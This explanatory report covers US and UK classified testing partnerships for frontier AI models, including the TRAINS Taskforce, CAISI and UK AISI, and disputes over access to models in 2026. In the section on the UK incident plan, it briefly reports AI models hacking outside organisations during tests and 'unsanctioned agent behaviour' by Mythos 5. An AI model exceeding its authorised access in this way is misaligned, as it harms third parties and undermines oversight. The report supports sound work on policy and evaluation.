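# Classified national-security testing partnerships for frontier AI models

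## What is a classified testing partnership, and why would an AI institute need one?

In a classified testing partnership, a civilian AI institute and its government's security agencies test an AI model together and keep part of the work secret. The institute provides access to the model and skill in measuring what it can do. The agencies provide knowledge they are not allowed to publish, such as the design of nuclear warheads or the methods hostile states use to break into networks. The United States and Britain both have such partnerships, and AI companies in both countries give testers access to their models under voluntary agreements.

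### Models, tests and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The definition is loose because the frontier moves every few months. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The order does not define the threshold but calls for a classified process to determine which models qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

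An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. Other evaluations give the model software tools and a job to finish, such as breaking into a practice network. Red teaming is less structured, with experts acting as an adversary and trying whatever they can think of to get harmful help or behaviour out of the model. The term is older than AI testing. In cybersecurity, it generally means imitating an adversary's attack to find weak points in an organisation's systems, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

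An AI safety institute is a government body that runs such tests and studies the risks of advanced AI. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

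The institute is tiny for that workload. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The British institute, UK AISI, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. Neither institute has its own weapons laboratory or intelligence service.

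### How classification works

Classified information is information that a government restricts, by law or order, to people with a security clearance and a need to know. American presidents have usually set the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) established three levels, based on the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage.

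A person must meet three conditions to see classified material. An agency must have found them eligible (a clearance), they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they must need the particular information for an authorised government task. The last condition matters for an AI institute because a clearance alone gives access to very little. A tester with a Top Secret clearance still may not read a file on warhead design unless someone in the executive branch decides that the tester's work requires it.

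The rules also require agencies to keep unauthorised people out of any computer system that stores or processes classified information, and nobody may take such information off official premises without permission. In practice, agencies do their classified computing on networks cut off from the public internet. A frontier model normally runs in a commercial data centre, so a tester cannot send it a question containing classified information over an ordinary connection. Testing therefore requires either moving the model to a protected system or keeping classified information out of the questions.

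Under the 2009 order, a compilation of individually unclassified facts may be classified if it reveals a connection that the separate facts do not. This provision fits AI testing well because language models are very good at compiling information. A government report that collects a model's best answers about a weapon could therefore be classified even if every sentence in it also appears in a public library.

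Nuclear-weapon information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act. When Congress passed the act in 1946, it kept the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and named the protected information Restricted Data, as *Security Classification of Information* recounts. The current definition dates from the 1954 version of the act. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers "all information" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has since declassified or removed from the category.

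Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, but the definition of Restricted Data covers "all" data of the kind it describes, without that limit. The implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) extend to any person who might generate information that turns out to be Restricted Data. Only the Department of Energy may make the first determination that something is Restricted Data, and only that department may declassify it, according to its *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010), written for holders of its "Q" clearance. Documents that contain Restricted Data are never declassified automatically, whereas ordinary classified information can be declassified on a set date.

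### What the civilian tester cannot judge

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether a model can reproduce the secret recipe of a famous soft drink. The model gives a fluent answer with ingredients, quantities in grams and an order of mixing. A food chemist confirms that the ingredients exist, the quantities are plausible and the answer sounds professional. But because the chemist has never seen the real recipe, they can't tell whether the answer is nearly right or goes wrong at the one step that gives the drink its taste.

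An employee of the drinks company could tell at a glance, but she has signed a promise not to discuss the recipe, and even a short verdict can break that promise. If she says that the first five ingredients are correct and the sixth is wrong, she has confirmed five of the six ingredients. If she only says "this is worrying", the tester has to take her word for it.

A civilian who tests a model for weapons risk can't check its answers against classified information, and can't build a bomb to see whether they are right. The law also restricts what the tester can do with an accurate answer. A tester with no nuclear clearance who gets one from a model has no authority to decide whether it is Restricted Data, and if it is, may have no right to keep a copy or send it to a colleague. The same law limits what AI companies can do on their own.

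A tester who mistakes confident prose for expertise will raise a false alarm, which is a serious risk because language models write confidently about things they get wrong. Another tester may see only familiar textbook material and miss the detail that a weapons designer would recognise as the hard part. Testers need to estimate uplift, which is how much better a person would do at a harmful task with the model than with other available sources. This requires some knowledge of where real attempts get stuck, and for nuclear weapons that knowledge is largely secret.

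### Who holds the knowledge

In the United States, the Department of Energy holds the nuclear knowledge, having inherited the work of the Manhattan Project. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's warheads and works to keep nuclear material away from other states and terrorists. Among the department's national laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads and Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts. Other laboratories study reactors, materials, biology and computing.

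The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so it knows from both kinds of work how skilled attackers get into networks. The Department of Homeland Security deals with threats inside the country. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of power, water and other essential services, and it knows which weaknesses those operators have. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund and conduct medical research and know a great deal about dangerous pathogens. Most of that knowledge is in published journals, so a partner can be useful without contributing secret information.

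All of these American bodies were represented from the start on the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that the US AI Safety Institute convened in November 2024. However, the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the department and ten of its laboratories but does not mention the NNSA separately.

Britain has fewer bodies, with broader jobs. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is roughly equivalent to the NSA and knows how foreign states spy and attack through computer networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helps British organisations defend themselves and sees the attacks that reach them. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, holds the country's expertise in defence against chemical and biological weapons, much of it at Porton Down in Wiltshire.

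Even with all their expertise, the security agencies need a civilian institute, partly for its access to companies' models. The American institute's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the institute as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and companies have been willing to lend it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Unlike most weapons designers, the institute also specialises in AI measurement.

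According to the same page, CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" and coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons, as examples of the risks the institute will focus on.

CAISI said in May 2026 that its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support tests "in classified environments". It did not say how many of its 40-odd evaluations took place in one, so we can't conclude that most government testing is secret.

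### Testing a model is different from using it

Governments also buy frontier models for their own soldiers and analysts. This is easy to confuse with testing because the same companies and many of the same agencies are involved. Testers want to know what harm a stranger could do with a model, while military buyers want to know whether it will do a job reliably and within the rules. A model that is very good at finding security holes in software is therefore a concern for testers, but buyers may find that skill useful.

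A company can fall out with the military as a customer and still let the government test its models, as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did in 2026. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and President Trump and the Defense Secretary set out a six-month phase-out of its tools across government. But Anthropic also renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI, which was in place that May while two lawsuits over the dispute were still open, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

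The administration put the two activities in separate documents in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review in which agencies get 30 days to examine a new model before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued three days later, directs officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The separation is incomplete because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the executive order also directs agencies to assess how advanced models might serve in both defensive and offensive cyber operations, and the NSA has duties under both documents. An agency that tests a model for danger may therefore also have a use for what it finds. This gives outsiders some reason to ask who else reads the results, though it does not make the tests wrong.

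### Two questions for the evidence

The case for these partnerships depends first on whether secret expertise makes the tests better. Such expertise seems essential for nuclear weapons, but its value is less clear in other fields, since biologists publish most of what they know and plenty of skilled hackers have never held a clearance. People who have spent their careers on state weapons programmes may also be poor judges of what an amateur with a chatbot would attempt. The most persuasive evidence would be a direct comparison in which cleared and uncleared experts judge the same model's answers, and the cleared experts catch errors or dangers that the others miss. A list of impressive agencies is much weaker evidence because it only shows who was invited.

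The second question is how much outsiders can learn about the testing. As a civilian agency, CAISI used to share its findings with the public and other researchers. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and analysts doubted that the openness would survive if security agencies gained more control. That August the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role in the voluntary testing programme but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

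The secrecy covers the programme's rules as well as its results. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. The administration then still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

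## What was the TRAINS Taskforce set up to do, and what is known of its work?

The US AI Safety Institute convened the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 to bring the security agencies' knowledge into its tests of AI models. The government has said who joined and which risks they would work on, but it has not published a list of the taskforce's tests or any of its results. The taskforce's position became less secure in June 2026, when President Trump rescinded the memorandum it was meant to carry out.

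| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 24 October 2024 | President Biden signs National Security Memorandum 25, which divides AI testing among agencies |
| 20 November 2024 | The institute announces the TRAINS Taskforce |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
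| 5 June 2026 | President Trump rescinds the 2024 memorandum and replaces it |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI has become CAISSI |

### Access to the models

In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it models to test. They were the first of their kind between the American government and the AI industry. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Early access gives a developer time to fix problems or add safeguards before the public starts using a model. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest such improvements to both companies.

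The agreements were memorandums of understanding and were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A company could therefore hold back a model without breaching a contract. NIST's announcement did not mention classified testing or assign the security agencies any role.

### Who was to test which risk

Two months later, President Biden set out the security agencies' role in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25. He made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and told the Commerce Department to build a lasting capability for unclassified tests before release. Those tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" (roughly,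 a model's ability to act without human direction), as well as risks to civil rights, privacy and free expression where appropriate.

Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields, also voluntary for the companies. The White House set each deadline as a number of days from signature, which gives these dates:

| Risk | Responsible body | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
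| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy, mainly the NNSA | Seek to develop rapid tests, classified and unclassified | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
| Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy | US AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
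| Chemical and biological | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Write a roadmap for future classified tests | 22 May 2025 |
| Chemical and biological | Department of Energy | Start a pilot project able to run classified tests | 21 July 2025 |

The White House gave the NSA and the Department of Energy four months to prepare for cyber and nuclear testing, but gave chemical and biological testers seven months to produce a plan. One item in that plan was how to keep others from mistaking the tests for offensive weapons development. A secret government project to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen more dangerous could look a lot like a weapons programme.

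The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. The NNSA was to create automated tests, an interface for human red teamers, and the technical and legal means to move models quickly and securely into its facilities. The models included companies' private models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once the NNSA had a model at the right classification level, the department had 30 days to finish its first evaluations. It was to test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, extra training that might improve its performance on the task. Without testing fine-tuned versions, the department could underestimate what a determined user could do with a model.

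The White House did not explain why it excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work, but the reason is fairly clear from the tasks involved. The tests could involve Restricted Data, so the Commerce Department could not have led them without going back to the Department of Energy for decisions about the results. The Energy Department also had to advise the President on any steps needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data, so its evaluations covered leaks of secrets as well as help with building nuclear weapons.

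The Department of Energy also had an interest in using these models. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm committed the department to using frontier AI for its science, energy and security missions. The White House had tried to keep the institute out of such work. The agency that wanted to use a model, rather than the institute, was responsible for judging whether it suited the government's own national-security purposes.

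NSM-25 required agencies that tested AI systems to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. The institute and the Department of Energy each had to report to the President at least once a year.

All the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. It is not publicly known whether the agencies met them. The reports were due to the President and other officials, and the agencies had no duty to publish them, so the lack of public results is only weak evidence that the work did not happen.

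### The taskforce of November 2024

The institute created TRAINS to do the coordinating that the President had asked for in NSM-25, although the testing section of NSM-25 does not mention a taskforce. The institute announced TRAINS on 20 November 2024, shortly before the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

The institute chaired the taskforce. Members from the Defense Department included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Department of Homeland Security took part, including CISA, as did the NIH from the health department. The Department of Energy took part with ten national laboratories: the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River.

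The taskforce planned to work on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks, and the announcement's list ended with "and more". The White House had set no testing deadline for critical infrastructure or conventional military capabilities, and the announcement did not explain what a test of conventional military capabilities would measure. It might measure whether a model can help design ordinary weapons or plan an attack, but that is a guess.

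Members would lend their expertise and technical facilities, develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The announcement does not mention classified testing, so it does not establish that TRAINS is a team of cleared experts who test models in a secure room. NSM-25 assigned classified tests to the individual agencies. A coordinating group could support those tests by comparing methods and passing on findings, without running any classified tests itself.

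The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a taskforce member, named its representatives in December 2024 (PNNL, 2024). They were Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before deployment and to help determine whether people could use them for harmful activities. The laboratory did not describe either representative as a weapons specialist. They could presumably consult colleagues who were, but the laboratory's membership does not show that its most secret knowledge was used in the tests.

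### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

When the taskforce was set up, Donald Trump had just won the presidential election and intended to repeal the Biden executive order behind the institute. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that this left the institute's future in doubt. The institute survived, but with a different name and different duties.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI kept the unclassified evaluations, now focused on "demonstrable risks". It was also to assess foreign AI systems, search them for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour, and assess how the United States was doing against its competitors. Lutnick's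 list left out the risks to civil rights and privacy that Biden had wanted tested, and it did not name autonomy. Lutnick kept the division of labour with the security agencies but set no deadlines for their joint work.

TRAINS also survived. In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISI as the government's "central hub" for testing models and said it still led the taskforce. The slides listed the other members as Homeland Security (including CISA), Energy, the NSA, the NIH and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). These were the same departments and agencies that had joined at the start.

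Two months later, on 4 May 2026, NIST updated its copy of the founding announcement, which the Department of Energy had also published. It added a note that TRAINS had continued to expand and now included participants from more than ten agencies. Several agencies may have joined that spring, or the slides may have been out of date when they gave a lower number. NIST did not name the new participants or say what they contributed.

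### The agreements of May 2026

The day after that update, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the 2024 memorandums, they allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, and they also provide for joint research. CAISI linked them to Lutnick's directions and to America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. It did not mention NSM-25, which was then still in force.

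CAISI also said that the new agreements built on "previously announced partnerships", which it had renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took these to be earlier voluntary agreements with the same three companies, while MeriTalk took them to be the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's reading fits better with the separate report that Anthropic had renegotiated its agreement.

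According to CAISI, developers frequently supply reduced-safeguard models, which have some or all of their refusals and filters removed. These help security testers find out what a model knows. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, the tester learns that its safeguards worked that time, but not what would happen if someone got round them.

The announcement contains the most specific official account of what TRAINS does. Evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's evaluations, and they "regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. The wording permits evaluators to participate but does not show how often they do. It describes feedback as an actual practice, but that feedback could be anything from general comments at a monthly meeting to a nuclear physicist's detailed verdict on a set of answers.

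CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by then, but it has not said how many involved other agencies, so the total should not be credited to the taskforce. One published evaluation compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with its rivals and found it weaker in several areas, including accuracy, security and cost efficiency. No comparable result has been published under the taskforce's name.

Press coverage made the classified testing sound more certain than it was. Nextgov/FCW reported that the three companies' models "will be tested" in classified environments, but CAISI had said only that the agreements support such testing, which may not begin until years after an agreement is made.

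### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump withdrew the instructions that TRAINS had been created to carry out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance, so the 2024 testing assignments, the annual reporting requirement and the 30-day rule for sharing results no longer bind the agencies.

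Commentators have interpreted the change in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the memorandum and Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, as signs that the administration was becoming more careful. The first reading fits the memorandum, at least, better. It opens with a complaint that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy", and most of its deadlines concern buying, securing and using AI.

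The Hindustan Times reported that a section of the memorandum on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. The published text never mentions CAISI, TRAINS, or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Unlike Biden's, Trump's memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary.

The memorandum calls for some testing for other purposes, but this does not replace the 2024 instruction to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA were to form partnerships with willing AI companies by early October 2026. These may include joint red-team exercises to protect American AI from threats such as malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's outputs. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were also to propose standard ways of testing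 AI for national-security use. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI "test range".

A classified annex, due by early September 2026, may contain a replacement. The memorandum also leaves each agency's legal powers intact, so the Department of Energy can still test models for nuclear risk under its own authority. CAISI had based its May agreements on Lutnick's directions, so it didn't need NSM-25 to keep testing models or inviting other agencies to help. TRAINS could therefore continue without the 2024 memorandum, but its members would be sharing their results by choice or under an instruction that the public has not seen.

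### CAISSI and the White House

In late September 2026, Trump ordered departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one for the time being. The institute's name changed again as a result, and by 12 October news reports were calling it CAISSI. NIST describes the institute's role towards industry much as before, but refers to "SI systems" instead of AI systems.

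Who runs the institute matters more for TRAINS. Some administration officials had complained in June that Executive Order 14409 directed a new group to do work that CAISI was doing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned in October to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

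By November the institute had no permanent director. Its previous two had left within the year, one of them days after he was hired, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials, quoted anonymously in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress findings. Others thought that being closer to the President might bring the institute more influence and money. More influence could help the taskforce, which depends on much larger agencies to lend it experts, but the institute, which chairs it, would be less independent.

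A founding member, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, also changed its name in November, becoming the Super Intelligence Office. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department said that existing programmes and defence partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". It did not say whether these included TRAINS.

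### Signs of work since May 2026

The institute itself has stayed active. In June, unnamed sources told reporters that it was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, although officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments. According to a list of recent news from NIST, the institute later issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation.

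In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale was already on NIST's March list of outside partners, which also included the research organisations RAND and SecureBio. These partnerships let the institute use private benchmarks and share improved versions of them. DualChem is evidence that the institute works with industry on chemical risk, but not that cleared experts from the taskforce were involved in the benchmark.

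The last official statements about TRAINS itself date from 4 and 5 May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25. The government has not said whether the taskforce has closed or still meets.

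## How does the British institute work with defence, intelligence and cyber agencies?

UK AISI belongs to a civilian department and has a separate relationship with each security agency. It works with Dstl on science that could help a weapons programme, with the NCSC on cyber risks and with the Home Office on crime. The government has named these partners but has published little about what they do together. The institute has much more money than its American counterpart, but it relies on American companies for most of the leading models, and no British law requires those companies to share them. That became a problem in September 2026, when Anthropic released a model without giving it to the institute.

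### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the choice in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wanted the name to reflect the institute's focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department.

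In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) called these the priorities that the team had "always focused on", so by his account the work changed less than the name did. But he also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse. He kept one older concern, warning that future risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

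### What each partnership involves

Kyle was most specific about Dstl, the defence laboratory. He told Onwurah that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with it to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning its abilities in fields where the same knowledge has peaceful and military uses. He did not say whether Dstl's staff write the test questions, mark the answers or just give advice, or whether they use classified information.

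The criminal-misuse team is the closest the institute has to a joint team. It is part of the institute and does research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and domestic security. Kyle told Onwurah that he had launched the team, but told Parliament the same day that the institute "will" launch it, so it had probably only just started. The team needs to know how criminals operate. Police forces have this knowledge and keep some of it confidential, but it is very different from secret information about how to build a warhead.

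He was vaguer about the NCSC, saying that the institute was "building on the expertise" of the centre, which could mean anything from daily joint work to using its published advice. He did not name GCHQ, the centre's parent agency, in either document. He mentioned "the national security community", which presumably includes GCHQ, but did not describe what it does. He also listed the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a research body concerned with AI and national security, among the institute's partners, but named no joint project.

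Kyle did not mention seconded staff, shared threat assessments or tests that one body commissions from another. Government agencies ordinarily cooperate in these ways, and some of these arrangements may well exist. Without such details, outsiders can't tell how much of the institute's judgement about weapons rests on secret knowledge and how much on its own scientists' work.

### The plan for incidents involving AI agents

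In October 2026 the government gave the institute and the NCSC a more definite joint task, to work out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision). According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread further than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. In several cases, models had already hacked outside organisations, including governments, during tests. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would join the two bodies to "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain such incidents, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported.

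The two bodies' skills complement each other well here, since the NCSC helps organisations deal with intrusions and the institute studies how agents behave. The institute had recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But the plan is at an early stage. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, criticised the wider package for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

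The government also wants to use frontier models to defend its own systems. Two pilot projects had already helped it find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, and it planned to extend the projects. This gives Britain a second reason to want early access to new models, because it could fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

### How the British design differs from the American one

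| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | UK AISI, through separate partnerships | The institute, as chair of the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Who holds the secret knowledge | Dstl, the NCSC and the wider national security community | The Energy Department's laboratories, the NSA and other defence and homeland security bodies |
| What they publish | Some of the institute's test results, with little on what the agencies contributed | Some of CAISI's evaluations until officials told it to stop in June 2026; no results from TRAINS |
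| Institute's yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million |

The American arrangements were more formal, at least on paper, because President Biden's 2024 memorandum set out which agency would run which tests and by when. Kyle set no deadlines and did not say who leads when the institute and a security agency test the same model. This leaves the British institute more freedom to run tests itself but gives Parliament less to check the work against.

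Kyle did not mention nuclear weapons or the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads. The institute and the Establishment may still work together in secret, but the documents of February 2025 describe no British counterpart to the NNSA's role in the United States.

Britain has been more open about results. In April 2026 the institute published its cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within six days of the model's announcement, and two days later the government wrote to business leaders about the danger (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). That month, a written answer to Parliament said the institute had tested more than 30 models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). America's CAISI had a similar total in May, despite its much smaller budget. However, the totals are a poor measure of the work, because a test can take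 an afternoon or several weeks.

The British institute is the best-funded government AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It can pay technical experts double the normal civil service salary because the government counts the cost as research and development, according to Farrell. It can also approve new staff faster. Its large technical staff can do work for which the American institute might have to borrow experts from other agencies.

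The institute's funding may grow. The government's autumn 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute would receive at most part of it.

### How American controls reached an ally

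The British government set up the institute in November 2023. By May 2024 a Commons committee was expressing "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The concern then was about the companies, but in 2026 the American government also became an obstacle to access.

That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. He did so ten days after the White House published Executive Order 14409, which gave American agencies an early look at new models. Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Lutnick's wording made no exception for close intelligence allies such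 as Britain.

The restrictions were temporary, but they showed that Washington could cut off a foreign tester by giving an order to the developer, without having to deal with the tester's government.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given UK AISI the model to test before release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, according to IT Pro, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release a week earlier.

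The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. This is strong evidence because de Zoete was writing on the record about his own institute, and his account matches Anthropic's public description of the model as available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic had also said that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to the Greek outlet Enikos in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. So Anthropic had not singled out the British testers, and the American government had some part in deciding who would get access next.

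On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

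A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story that Business Standard carried. People in both governments gave the same account, which makes it more credible, but the British official was also unnamed. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said the institute was still working closely with Washington and both companies.

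The effect of the request is less clear. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which seems at odds with a policy of holding back every new model. Both accounts can be true if American testers finished with Astra first and OpenAI then gave it to the institute. Politico's report is therefore good evidence of a request for delay, but it doesn't show that OpenAI refused the institute a model. Infosecurity Magazine overstated the evidence when it wrote that the Trump administration had "blocked" access for all testing bodies outside the United States.

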